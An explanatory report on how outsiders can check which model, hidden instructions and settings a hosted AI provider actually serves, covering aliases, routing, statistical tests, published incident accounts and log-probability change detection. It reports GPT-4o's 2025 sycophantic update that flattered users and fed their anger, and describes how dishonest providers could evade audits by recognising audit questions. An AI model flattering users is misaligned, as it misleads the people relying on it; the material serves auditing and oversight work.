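# Verifying which model and instructions a hosted AI provider serves

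## What a hosted model's name does and does not fix

A large language model is a program that continues text. Its behaviour comes mainly from its weights, the billions of numbers that a developer sets during training. Most users never have a copy of the weights. They use a hosted model, which a company, called the provider, runs on its own machines. The provider answers requests over the internet, either through an app such as ChatGPT or through an API, an interface that lets other software send requests directly. The address at which the provider answers requests for a named model is called an endpoint. The response is text, usually with the model's name attached.

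The provider supplies a hosted model's name. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) surveyed what nine model developers and seven hosting companies disclose. They found no public way for an outsider to check, for any of the nine developers, that the served weights, hidden instructions and filters match the system the developer had evaluated for safety.

Some hosted models are open-weight, so an auditor can download and run a reference copy for comparison. Even then, the model's name only loosely describes the service, because many companies sell access to the same model on different terms. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, measured such services in late 2025 and described each one by eight properties: model variant, provider, protocol, context length, price, speed, reliability and the time of measurement.

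### The path of one question

Suppose a tenant opens a chat app, picks a model by name and types "Can my landlord keep my deposit?"

The app puts a system prompt before those six words. This prompt may set the tone, give the date, list tools and rule out topics. A developer who reaches the model through the API writes their own system prompt, but the provider can put another one ahead of it. Willison (2025), in *GPT-5 has a hidden system prompt*, asked GPT-5 for the date through the API and got the right day. When Willison added a system prompt telling the model to speak French, it replied in French and still gave the date. A provider can change its system prompts at any time, for all users or only some.

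Many apps also insert notes from earlier conversations. If the notes record that the tenant lives in Ohio, the answer may cite Ohio law, while a neighbour with no history gets a general answer. The provider decides what the app stores and how much of it reaches the model.

A hosted service may also use a router, software that decides which model answers. In *GPT-5*, Willison (simonw) quoted OpenAI's description of GPT-5 in ChatGPT at its 2025 launch: a fast model for most questions, a slower reasoning model for hard ones, a router to choose between them, and a mini version of each for users who had reached a usage limit. One name therefore covered four models. A router would probably classify the tenant's question about a deposit as easy, but the tenant cannot tell which model answered. API customers cannot tell either, since Abraham and Bucknall found no provider that disclosed the route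 in its responses.

The provider could then run the request on a smaller model from the same family, or on the right model stored in fewer bits, which is called quantization. A model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and 70 at 8 bits. This saves a lot of hardware and usually changes the answers only slightly. Of the seven hosts in the survey, only Together AI published the precision of individual models. It listed OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b at a four-bit format, while Groq served the same model without stating its precision. Large customers also lack this kind of information. *compar:IA* (2026), a paper on the French government's site for comparing chatbots, reports that some hosts may serve reduced-precision models there without disclosing it, and that the site's operators cannot verify whether a closed model's answer involved extra processing or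 routing.

The same weights can give different results under different serving software. In *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect of Inference*, Masoudian, Elchafei and colleagues (2026) ran three small open-weight models through five software packages with all randomness switched off. Llama 3.2 1B's benchmark scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, changed by an average of 0.049 under LangChain, which ran the same weights but handled the prompt differently. Under vLLM, its scores barely changed, but Qwen2.5 1.5B's changed by 0.025. These models are tiny by current standards, and larger models may not show changes of the same size.

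Sampling settings control how the model picks words, and reasoning effort controls how much it thinks first. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, GPT-6.1 Sol accepts five effort levels from "low" to "max", runs at "medium" by default, and lets an application change the level mid-conversation. The level can affect a model's answers considerably. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, put moral dilemmas to ten models in 23 reasoning configurations. With reasoning off, the wording, order and labels of the answer options all swayed Claude Opus 5, but at maximum reasoning those effects were all small. Huang therefore treats the model version, request settings and date of serving as part of what is being measured.

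Last, a filter may inspect the draft answer and block it. Abraham and Bucknall note that Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service applies a content filter by default that OpenAI's own API does not. A customer can therefore get different behaviour from the same model depending on which service they use.

### Aliases and snapshots

Providers offer aliases, which they may point at new versions, and snapshots, which are meant to stay with one version. DeepSeek's alias `deepseek-chat` pointed to ten documented releases over nineteen months. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) records new versions behind `chat-latest` on 6 August, 7 October and 24 November. Google promises two weeks' notice by email before it changes the model behind a "latest" alias, and says only that its stable models "usually don't change".

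A model name's format does not show whether it is an alias or a snapshot. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, `claude-sonnet-4-5` is an alias for a dated snapshot, whereas `claude-sonnet-4-6`, which has the same format, is itself a snapshot. All nine developers in the survey had versioned names, but only five documented one that customers could pin, and only two published a list of which model each alias currently pointed to. None of the seven developers that ran both a chat app and an API disclosed which snapshot the app was using.

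A snapshot fixes only part of what determines a hosted model's behavior. Anthropic promises not to update the weights or configuration behind a model ID, but says the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic around the model can change. It says such a change is the most likely cause if a stable ID starts to behave differently. In September 2026, OpenAI fixed an image-encoding fault without changing the names `gpt-6-sol` and `gpt-6-luna`. A snapshot also doesn't fix the app's system prompt or the effort level, which the app's developer chooses from those the snapshot allows.

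Replicate goes furthest of the hosts in the survey by naming each version with a hash, a short value computed from the content that would change if any of the content did. Abraham and Bucknall count this as a way to verify that the served version is bit-identical to an evaluated one. That seems a little generous, because the hash ties a name to particular content, but the customer still has to trust Replicate to run it.

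### Why identical requests get different answers

A model writes in tokens, pieces of text that are often a word or part of one. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the serving software picks a token, appends it and runs the model again. If the tenant's answer could begin with "No" (probability 0.5), "It" (0.3) or "Yes" (0.2), the log probabilities are the natural logarithms of these numbers, −0.69, −1.20 and −1.61. Logarithms are convenient because the probability of a whole answer is a long product, which they turn into a sum. Log probabilities are valuable to an auditor because one reply that includes them gives information that would otherwise take hundreds of replies to estimate. Some endpoints return them, but OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra does not.

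The temperature, T, controls how often the software picks less likely tokens. It raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. At T = 1, the probabilities don't change. At T = 0.5, "No" rises from 0.5 to 0.66 and "Yes" falls from 0.2 to 0.11. At T = 0, by convention, the software always picks the most likely token.

Setting the temperature to zero usually makes answers more repeatable, but rounding can still make them differ. In ordinary double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes to 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) comes to 0.6. The order in which a server adds numbers can depend on the chip and on how many other requests it is processing. When two tokens are almost tied, a rounding difference can change which one is chosen, and the rest of the answer may then differ too. Two different answers to the same question are therefore not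 evidence that the provider swapped the model, though temperature zero doesn't prevent a swap between requests either. An auditor has to compare how often each answer occurs.

### False alarms and power

Statisticians judge a test by its false-alarm rate, the chance that it flags an honest endpoint, and its power, the chance that it flags a dishonest or changed one.

In the deposit example, an auditor knows from a reference copy that the model opens with "No" half the time. Before sending the question to the endpoint 100 times, the auditor decides to flag the endpoint if "No" comes up 40 times or fewer, or 60 times or more. The test will flag an endpoint that serves the reference model by chance about 5.7% of the time. If the provider has substituted a model that opens with "No" 65% of the time, the test will flag it about 88% of the time.

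If the provider sends only a fifth of requests to the substitute, the overall frequency of "No" becomes 53%, and power falls to about 10%, barely better than the false-alarm rate. To get back to 88%, the auditor needs roughly 25 times as many requests, because the gap is a fifth as large and the required sample grows with the inverse square of the gap.

A false-alarm rate that is acceptable for one test is too high when the test is repeated many times. If run daily, this test would flag an honest endpoint about 21 times a year. If run once on each of 1,000 endpoints, 20 of which had been fully substituted, it would produce about 73 flags, about 56 of them on honest providers. Publicly accusing a company requires a much stricter threshold, which means sending more requests or accepting less power to detect substitution.

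### Four questions

People who ask whether a provider is serving "the real model" may be asking any of four questions, each of which needs different evidence.

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) defines a provider as honest if, for every prompt x, its endpoint produces each answer y with the same probability as the named model would: P_actual(y|x) = P_spec(y|x). Testing this requires a reference copy of the model or another endpoint that the auditor trusts. Asking the model its name gives only weak evidence, since a system prompt can tell it to give a false one.

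To check whether a hosted model has changed since the last test, an auditor needs only their own earlier records. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) distinguishes this task from fingerprinting, which looks for patterns that tell one model from another and often tries to ignore small variations. A change detector should react to any variation, but it cannot detect that a provider has served the wrong model since monitoring began.

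Confirming that a provider serves the advertised weights doesn't reveal what instructions precede a user's message. Hidden instructions also make the model harder to identify, because they change P_actual even when the weights are as advertised. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) warn in *AgentProv* that prompts added by a provider can distort text enough to make an honest provider fail existing tests for model substitution.

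A user cannot find out alone whether others get the same model and instructions. That takes evidence from several accounts, preferably with different histories, locations and subscription plans.

### Four kinds of provider

A test can detect a difference without showing its cause. Cai and colleagues point out that a provider might reroute requests to a different variant merely because the requested one is overloaded. The provider's likely motive still matters when choosing a test, because it determines whether the provider would try to defeat the test.

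Some providers disclose changes to their models. OpenAI (2026) announced an update to GPT-5.5 Instant in its May release notes and kept the model's name. A customer who reads the notes knows when to test again, but may not know what to look for.

Other providers release a faulty update by mistake and don't notice. Such a provider would want to know about the fault and has no reason to evade a test, so repeatedly testing its model with a fixed set of questions can work well.

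A provider that cheats to save money is the usual opponent in the research literature. *IMMACULATE* (2026) assumes a rational company that departs from its promises to cut computing costs or inflate bills. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) grades such companies by effort. The laziest swap the model and ignore the traffic. More careful ones recognise known audit questions and send those to the genuine model, and the most determined try to imitate its pattern of answers. The profit motive gives the auditor some help here, because a substitution has to touch a good deal of traffic to be worth the trouble. If a fifth of ordinary requests go to the cheap model, 20 ordinary-looking requests will all miss it only about 1% of the time. (Hitting the substitute is of course easier than recognising it.)

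That reasoning fails for a provider that steers chosen users, say by giving one group of voters or one company's staff slanted answers. Steering doesn't have to save money, and it may affect only one account in a million. A provider could do it with ordinary routing rules, which already decide at the edge of its network which clients get which version of a model, as *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) describes. OpenAI has pledged in *Our approach to the Model Spec* never to use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT. Users can't directly check this, and an auditor who sends 10,000 requests from one account learns only what that account receives.

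## Changes made behind an unchanged model name

Several providers have published detailed accounts of what went wrong when a model got worse under the same name. Users often noticed the problem first, but only the provider had the logs needed to find the cause. These accounts are the best evidence available, though each company chose which incidents to explain and nobody outside can check the explanations.

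### A retrained model released without notice

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI moved ChatGPT's GPT-4o to a newly trained version and kept the name. The new version was sycophantic, in that it flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) gives the company's early view of the cause. OpenAI had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a good one. Together with other changes in the update, this probably weakened the main reward, which had kept flattery in check.

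OpenAI's automated tests of the update had looked good, and the small group of users who tried it early had seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and released the update based on the good results. It made no announcement because it expected the change to be fairly subtle.

By Sunday 27 April, user feedback had convinced OpenAI that the new GPT-4o model was too flattering. It edited the system prompt that night to curb the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the old model, which took about a day. In less than a week, the name GPT-4o had referred to the old model, the new model, the new model with altered instructions, and the old model again. A researcher who collected ChatGPT answers that week could not have used the model name to tell which version produced each answer. OpenAI has since promised to announce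 even subtle updates.

Four days is quick for this kind of discovery. It probably helped that anyone can recognise flattery in a single answer and that, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

### Faults in the serving system

Anthropic's Claude models got worse in August 2025 because of three separate faults in the software around them, although nobody had retrained the models. Anthropic runs them on three hardware platforms, a difficulty that readers raised in InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025).

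One fault sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers that Anthropic had set up for much longer inputs. According to the company's postmortem, the fault affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests when it began on 5 August, and a routine load balancing change on 29 August made it much worse. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of requests (a figure repeated in Briefly's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs Behind Claude Performance Issues*). Meanwhile, a misconfiguration on other servers put stray characters into answers, such as Thai letters in English text, and broke code. A third fault, in a compiler, affected how the next token was picked. The software used a faster, approximate method to find the most likely tokens, and the compiled version sometimes dropped the most likely one.

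Users had been complaining since early August. According to FAUN.dev's *Anthropic unveils three infrastructure bugs behind Claude's performance issues*, Anthropic rolled back the misconfiguration on 2 September and corrected the routing on 4 September. The compiler fault persisted in Claude Opus 3 until 12 September. The routing fix reached Google's cloud on 16 September and Amazon's on 18 September, a day after Anthropic had marked the incident resolved in *Model output quality* (2025). The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports that the company admitted its staff had missed the problems for too long.

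The routing fault helps explain why users disagreed so sharply about whether anything was wrong. Routing was "sticky", so once a conversation had reached a wrong server, its follow-up messages tended to go there too. Anthropic said about 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted. One programmer could therefore get poor responses repeatedly while a colleague with the same subscription saw nothing unusual.

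An outside auditor would also have struggled in the early weeks. When 0.8% of requests go to a wrong server, an auditor needs about 370 independent requests for a 95% chance of reaching one, compared with 18 requests when the rate is 16%. Because of the sticky routing, those requests would have to come from separate conversations, and the auditor would still have to recognise the bad answer.

Many users suspected that Anthropic was secretly reducing model quality at busy times to save money. The company denied this, and Willison quotes the denial in a note titled *Anthropic*: "We never reduce model quality due to demand, time of day, or server load." The faults Anthropic described are consistent with the denial, but only Anthropic could produce that kind of evidence.

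### Changed settings and instructions

Claude Code is Anthropic's programming tool, in which a model edits files and runs commands. In spring 2026 its users complained for weeks that the model had become less capable. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes.

| Change | In effect (2026) | Models affected |
|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
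| Earlier reasoning deleted on every turn once a session had been idle for an hour | 26 March to 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Length limits added to the system prompt | 16 to 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

Anthropic explained the new, lower default effort setting in a dialog box. It had found that high effort sometimes made the model think for so long that the program seemed frozen, and in its own tests medium effort did only slightly worse. Users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic added notices and a selector so that they could switch back, but most stayed on the default.

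A bug deleted the reasoning. Claude's reasoning normally stays in the conversation, so the model has its reasons for earlier edits available on each turn. Anthropic also caches a processed copy of recent conversations, which reduces the processing needed for the next request. After a long pause the cache expires and the whole conversation needs processing again, so Anthropic decided to reduce that work by removing old reasoning once, at that point. The faulty code kept removing it on every turn for the rest of the session. Claude continued the task with less and less of its earlier reasoning available, and users found it forgetful, repetitive and prone to odd choices. Each deletion also made the next request miss the cache, which Anthropic believes explains a seemingly unrelated complaint that usage limits were running out too fast.

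Losing earlier reasoning can greatly affect a model's performance. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of puzzle games. Its scores on the public games tripled when OpenAI switched on two settings, one that retains the model's reasoning and one that summarises long conversations to free up space. The result doesn't isolate the effect of either setting because OpenAI changed both together, but the model was the same throughout.

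The change to the system prompt was tiny. Opus 4.7 tends to be wordy, so Anthropic told it to write no more than 25 words between actions and no more than 100 in a final answer unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing found no harm. After users complained, Anthropic ran a wider set of tests while removing the prompt's lines one at a time, and one test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. No single user could have measured this. Suppose that the model had solved 70% of tasks before the change and 67% after it. At a 5% false-alarm rate, an auditor would need about 3,800 tasks on each side to detect the drop four times out of five. Reusing the same tasks would reduce the number, though it would still be large. (A prompt edit can also do obvious damage, as xAI found with its Grok chatbot in 2025.)

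Anthropic had trouble finding these faults even with full access. Each change affected different users at different times, so the reports looked like a vague general decline. The bug had passed human and automated code review as well as several layers of tests, and two unrelated experiments hid it from most staff. Finding and confirming its cause took more than a week.

An outside auditor who tested the models through the API would not have detected the three changes, because none of them affected the API. Anthropic could truthfully say that its API and the systems that run the models were unaffected, while users of its product were right that something had got worse. Much of the arguing over these incidents comes from assuming that "we haven't changed the model" and "the answers are worse" can't both be true.

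The evidence is thinner for two cases at OpenAI. Editor J reports in *GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7* that on 15 May 2026 the head of Codex, OpenAI's rival to Claude Code, acknowledged that two bugs had degraded GPT-5.5 in Codex over the previous 48 hours. In July, users reported that a hidden effort value for GPT-5.6 Sol had fallen from 960 to 128, and OpenAI staff reportedly called this a temporary experiment. If the users read the number correctly, this case adds to the difficulties in the Anthropic cases, because a user who chooses an effort level by name cannot know what number the provider has assigned to it or whether that number has changed.

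### Requests redirected to another model

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, announces most of its changes, and they are large. Its *Change Log* (2026) lists three updates between July and October 2026 that did not change the name customers use to call the model. On 31 July, DeepSeek replaced the preview model behind `deepseek-v4-flash` with a retrained version of the same size and architecture, so customers probably couldn't have detected the change from response speed. On 13 August it did much the same for `deepseek-v4-pro`. On 17 October it moved `deepseek-flash` to a version that scored 42.3 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of computer tasks, up from 31.2 for the previous version. Anyone who compared results from September and November under that name was comparing two different models.

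A version number in the name did little to prevent the model from changing. On 10 September DeepSeek retired V4 Flash and sent requests for `deepseek-v4-flash` to V4.1 Flash, which has a different architecture. In under five months, requests for that name had gone to three different models.

DeepSeek also planned to do this to a more expensive model. On 10 September, DeepSeek (2026) announced that from noon Beijing time on 14 September it would send every request for V4 Pro to V4.1 Flash and charge the lower Flash price. It argued that V4.1 Flash had beaten V4 Pro on performance, cost and speed in tests by several parties. TechNode's *DeepSeek formally launches V4.1 Flash, routes V4 Pro requests to Flash* (2026) reported the plan. DeepSeek also emailed its API users, one of whom posted the text as *DeepSeek v4 Pro discontinuation (email)* (2026). In the email, DeepSeek invited anyone comparing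 the two models to report problems, which gave customers about four days to do so.

DeepSeek then wrote in its change log that, "in response to user demand", it would keep V4 Pro running after 14 September, with billing unchanged. It did not correct the original announcement, so a customer who looked it up in late November would still have read that all V4 Pro requests were going to V4.1 Flash. The bill would have been a useful clue to which model was answering, since DeepSeek had said it would charge redirected requests at the Flash price, but a provider that substitutes a model secretly would not offer this clue.

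This is the closest of these cases to substitution. Customers objected even though DeepSeek announced the change in advance and planned to pass on the saving. Some had presumably tuned their software to V4 Pro, and that software could stop working even if the average score improved.

### Measuring drift by repeating a test

All these accounts depend on whether a provider is willing to publish. An outsider can instead ask the model the same questions on two dates and compare the answers.

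*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) is the best-known attempt to measure changes behind an unchanged model name, though it is now mostly of historical interest. It compared the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. OpenAI moved the alias `gpt-4` from the earlier snapshot to the later one that summer, so the comparison showed what users of the alias would experience. In the paper's first version, GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 7.4% to 86.8%. On 50 programming problems, the share of GPT-4's answers that ran and passed without editing fell from 52% to 10%. Many people took these results as proof that ChatGPT was getting less intelligent.

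Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, objected that the results showed a change in behaviour, not a loss of capability. All 500 numbers in the test were prime. They tried composite numbers and found that the March model nearly always answered "prime" and the June model nearly always answered "composite". Neither model was really working out the answer, so a test made only of primes made the March model look better. The apparent decline in programming arose because the June model had begun to wrap its programs in formatting marks, which the original researchers had tried to run along with the program.

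Chen, Zaharia and Zou revised the paper and added 500 composite numbers. On the balanced set, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84% in March to 51% in June. The critics' explanation fits the June figure very well, since a model that always said "composite" would score 50%, but a model that always said "prime" would also score 50%, well below the March figure. The three researchers attributed part of the fall to the June model being less likely to reason step by step when asked to. With the formatting marks removed, GPT-4's programming score rose from 52% to 70%, so the critics were right about that test and the model had improved.

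The change could still cause harm despite this objection. A company whose software ran GPT-4's programs directly would have seen most of them fail in June, even though the programs themselves were better. The mistake was to describe this change in behaviour as a decline in ability.

A repeat test also has to separate change from ordinary run-to-run variation. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) recommends a null test, which compares two samples from the same model as if they came from different dates and treats the gap as noise. Chen and colleagues had earlier done something similar, and reported that the same version's answers differed on 2.8% and 7.0% of repeated questions, far too little to account for a fall of 33 points.

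Smaller shifts need more care. Kaplan gives the example of a model whose rate of harmful answers more than doubles, from 0.4% to 0.9%. With 1,000 answers on each date, that is 4 harmful answers against 9, and a gap at least that large would appear about one time in five even if nothing had changed.

Kaplan tested the method on two small open-weight models, using 30 questions for each of two traits, one of which was willingness to accept shutdown. Each question was phrased in six ways. Kaplan counted the six phrasings as one observation because they tend to get similar answers, and counting them separately would have overstated the certainty of the results. The method correctly found no difference between two samples of an unchanged model, and it could reliably detect shifts of a few percentage points. Most of the noise came from the models and little from the AI judge that scored the answers,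 so an auditor with a fixed budget should add more questions before paying for a better judge.

Kaplan then retrained the models on harmful medical advice to create a change of known strength. With reasoning on, one model's answers looked normal even when three-quarters of its new training data was harmful, but with reasoning off, the same model's answers got steadily worse as that share rose. A provider may lower the default reasoning effort of a hosted model, and an auditor might then mistake the new setting for a new model, or detect a change that had been in the weights for months and think it was recent.

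Two repeat studies from 2026 found reversals, but neither established the cause. According to Kaplan, Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 through an alias twice, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. This is evidence of a change, but not that the provider broke a promise. Kaplan adds that neither Kirgis and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues stated how small a change their study could have detected.

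The other reversal is more dramatic because it occurred under a dated snapshot. In *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics*, Liu (2026) used GPT-4o to judge another model's answers. Software chose among 11 prompting strategies and gradually favoured those that GPT-4o preferred. Liu trained the software on one kind of task and then another, and measured how much the first round of training changed the outcome of the second. A score of zero means the first round had no effect, and Liu treats anything above 0.5 as strong. In May 2026, eight runs averaged 1.18 and ranged from 0.74 to 1.74. In June, eight runs of the same procedure under the same snapshot name all gave exactly zero.

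Liu measured ordinary variation properly, by repeating the whole experiment eight times on each occasion, and chance cannot explain the difference. But Liu had reached GPT-4o through a proxy, a middleman that passes requests along, and the proxy could have changed something. The paper is therefore wrong to call a silent update by OpenAI the only plausible explanation. When Liu repeated the test on 27 June by another route, the effect returned: one set of runs averaged 0.99 and another 1.25, both well inside the range from May. If OpenAI had altered the snapshot, it would have had to restore it within weeks.

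The exact zeros in every run are also odd, because the procedure involves random choices at every step and a changed preference should produce small, scattered numbers. They look more like the result of a connection or program that had stopped returning usable verdicts. Another of Liu's results also suggests a fault. In 30 runs with a model called qwen-plus, 83% gave zero and the overall average was 0.19, so the other five runs must have averaged about 1.1. That is close to the normal strong result, which means the effect was either fully present or missing entirely. A fault somewhere in the chain seems at least as likely as a silent update, and the rerun on 27 June is better read as evidence that the snapshot had stayed the same.

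### When users say that a model has got worse

A provider with many users will always have some who are sure that its model has declined. If 100,000 people each give a model 20 tasks a week, and the model succeeds 80% of the time, then in an average week about 3,200 of them will see at least eight failures instead of the usual four. Many of them will conclude that something has changed, and some will post about it.

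Now suppose the success rate really drops to 77%. The number of people with such a bad week rises to about 6,700, about twice as many as before the change, so one person's bad week is only weak evidence of a change. A doubling across the whole user base would be strong evidence, but only the provider can count it, and complaints also multiply when people read other complaints. This fits what Anthropic described in 2026, when it said it could not at first distinguish the reports from normal variation in feedback. The reports later proved right.

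OpenAI investigated a similar wave of complaints in October 2025 and came to a different conclusion. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that a dedicated group on the Codex team worked full-time for a week and found no single large fault. The team made OpenAI's staff use the same setup as customers, removed more than 60 feature switches and traced individual complaints to the hardware that had handled them. It also reran its tests on every version of the Codex command-line tool since 0.40 and on two months of prompt changes, and found no decline. It did not publish the sizes of these tests, so outsiders can't tell how small a decline the tests would have caught.

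The team did find several small faults. Some older hardware performed slightly worse, and OpenAI took it out of service. A bug in how the software picked tokens made the model switch languages mid-sentence in fewer than 0.25% of sessions. The users who had posted answers that lapsed into Korean therefore had good evidence of a real fault, because a healthy, unchanged system would almost never produce such answers.

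But people had also changed how they used Codex. They were connecting it to more outside tools, and a growing share of sessions ran so long that the software had to summarise the conversation and start afresh, a step called compaction. The team's tests confirmed that performance fell with each compaction. A programmer whose project had grown since the summer could therefore have got steadily worse results from the same model and mistaken the decline for a silent downgrade.

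Public evidence for a decline often doesn't distinguish between these possibilities. In spring 2026, a post on longform.social gathered several claims about Claude Opus 4.6. One developer had given the same prompt five times each to Opus 4.6 and the older Opus 4.5; the new model failed every time and the old one passed every time. This is convincing evidence that the two models differ on that prompt, but not that Opus 4.6 had changed since its release. The post also reported that Opus 4.6's score on a benchmark had fallen from 83.3% to 68.3% within weeks. That does compare Opus 4.6 at two different times, but if each run had 60 questions, the drop would be only borderline significant at the usual 5% level, and people tend to publicise the one benchmark that fell. A third claim, that an analysis of 6,852 sessions showed a 67% fall in reasoning depth, agrees in direction with the lower effort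 setting that Anthropic later described. Claude Code had in fact got worse, but Anthropic's own account is much better evidence of this than these tests.

Users can also mislead themselves when they rerun old prompts, because people save the answers that impressed them. If a model solves a problem 70% of the time and a user saves it only after a success, the rerun will fail 30% of the time and can never look better than the original. Across a collection of such prompts, an unchanged model will seem to have declined from 100% to 70%. To avoid this, a user has to choose the prompts before seeing the answers, run each one several times at the start, and keep the failures along with the successes.

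Complaints are most useful when they are specific enough for the provider to trace the problem and for other users to try to reproduce it. It helps to record the date, the product and its version, the effort setting and the full conversation. Anthropic credited users who sent feedback from inside Claude Code or posted examples that others could reproduce. OpenAI's team built a better feedback command so that engineers could trace a bad conversation to the machine that produced it.

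## Detecting a change from single output tokens

Catching a change before users complain means testing an endpoint continually, which gets expensive. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of DailyBench, which put benchmark questions to five models four times a day. It cost $5 a day and closed after 40 days. Two newer methods cost at most a few dollars a year because they send tiny prompts and request only one token. One needs log probabilities, and the other needs only the token.

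### Tracking log probabilities

Chauvin and colleagues send an endpoint the single letter "x" and ask for one token, along with the log probabilities of the 5 to 20 most likely tokens. Retraining or quantizing a model usually alters all of its weights, so even a meaningless prompt should produce slightly different probabilities afterwards.

Rounding also makes the log probabilities vary when nobody has changed the model. Over two weeks in August 2025, each token's log probability in GPT-4.1's responses to the prompt "x" fluctuated around a steady average, so the method compares averages.

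The auditor collects N responses on one occasion and N on another (the team's laboratory tests used ten). Each response lists only the top tokens, so a token may be missing from some responses. In that case the auditor fills in the lowest log probability that the response did include, since the missing one can't be higher. The auditor then averages each token's log probability on each occasion and takes the mean absolute difference:

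S = (1/n) Σ |ā₁(i) − ā₂(i)|

Here n is the number of different tokens seen, and ā₁(i) and ā₂(i) are the two averages for token i. Suppose three tokens average −0.70, −1.20 and −2.50 in March, and −0.75, −1.10 and −2.50 in April. The absolute differences are 0.05, 0.10 and 0, so S is 0.05.

A permutation test can show whether 0.05 is large given how noisy the endpoint is. The test pools the 20 responses, then repeatedly splits them at random into two groups of ten and recalculates S. If nothing has changed, the real split between March and April should look like any of the random ones. If only 4 random splits in 1,000 give an S of 0.05 or more, the p-value is 0.004, and an auditor who accepts a 1% false-alarm rate would flag the endpoint. The test assumes the noise is the same on both occasions, which may not hold if one set of requests went out at a busy time.

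### How small a change it can detect

The TinyChange benchmark consists of 58 altered copies of a model. Some copies get between 1 and 512 steps of extra training, each step on a single conversation. Others have random noise added to their weights, or have some of their weights removed, from about one in a thousand upwards. Applying the benchmark to five open-weight models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters gave 290 altered copies.

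It scored each test by its AUC, the probability that the test measures a larger distance for a changed model than for an unchanged one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect test scores 1. Log probability tracking averaged 0.915. A quiz of 100 algebra questions scored 0.878, and Model Equality Testing, which compares longer answers to 25 prompts, scored 0.670. Longer prompts hardly helped log probability tracking, with a 33-token prompt raising its AUC by only about 0.01 over the prompt "x". AUC doesn't show how often a test detects a change at the strict threshold that frequent testing requires.

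Log probability tracking's overall lead over the algebra quiz is uncertain, because the 95% confidence intervals overlap heavily (0.864 to 0.958 against 0.802 to 0.944). The lead is clearer for subtle changes. Log probability tracking still had an AUC of 0.9 when a copy had lost one weight in 1,024, while the quiz reached that AUC only when the copy had lost one in 16, and Model Equality Testing only when it had lost half. All three methods performed poorly on LoRA, a kind of retraining that uses less compute and makes much smaller changes. In the smallest model, one LoRA step moved the weights about 3,000 times less than one step of ordinary training.

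At the GPT-4.1 prices the team used, hourly sampling costs $0.14 a year with log probability tracking, $146 with Model Equality Testing and $332 with the algebra quiz. These figures cover one pass an hour, which for log probability tracking is a single request. The laboratory tests compared one set of ten passes with another, so running a complete new test every hour would cost about $1.40 a year with log probability tracking. The costs of the other two methods would also rise tenfold.

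### Changes on live endpoints

Chauvin and colleagues also monitored 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months in 2025. They compared each run of 24 responses with the 24 before it, which should even out any daily cycle in server load. They counted a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. An endpoint-year in the table is one endpoint watched for a year.

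| Provider | Changes per endpoint-year | Changes | Endpoint-years | Endpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fireworks | 2.2 | 9 | 4.1 | 14 |
| Lambda | 1.9 | 6 | 3.2 | 18 |
| Azure | 1.3 | 2 | 1.6 | 4 |
| Crusoe | 1.0 | 1 | 1.1 | 4 |
| Nebius | 0.9 | 7 | 8.2 | 36 |
| Chutes | 0.8 | 11 | 13.0 | 71 |
| xAI | 0.4 | 1 | 2.8 | 14 |
| OpenAI | 0.0 | 0 | 6.9 | 19 |
| Hyperbolic | 0.0 | 0 | 1.8 | 8 |
| DeepSeek | 0.0 | 0 | 0.1 | 1 |
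| All | 0.86 | 37 | 42.8 | 189 |

Most of these rates are based on only a few changes. OpenAI's observed rate of zero is consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.4 changes a year. DeepSeek's zero is almost uninformative because the team watched only one endpoint for about a month. Two of the 37 changes appeared on both the free and the paid endpoint for the same model, so there may have been only 35 separate events. All but three of the changes affected open-weight models, so the hosted version of a model can change even when its weights are public.

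The total is probably an undercount. An S of 1.0 means the listed probabilities changed by a factor of about 2.7 on average, and a single step of training would probably change them far less. The live survey was therefore much less sensitive than the laboratory tests.

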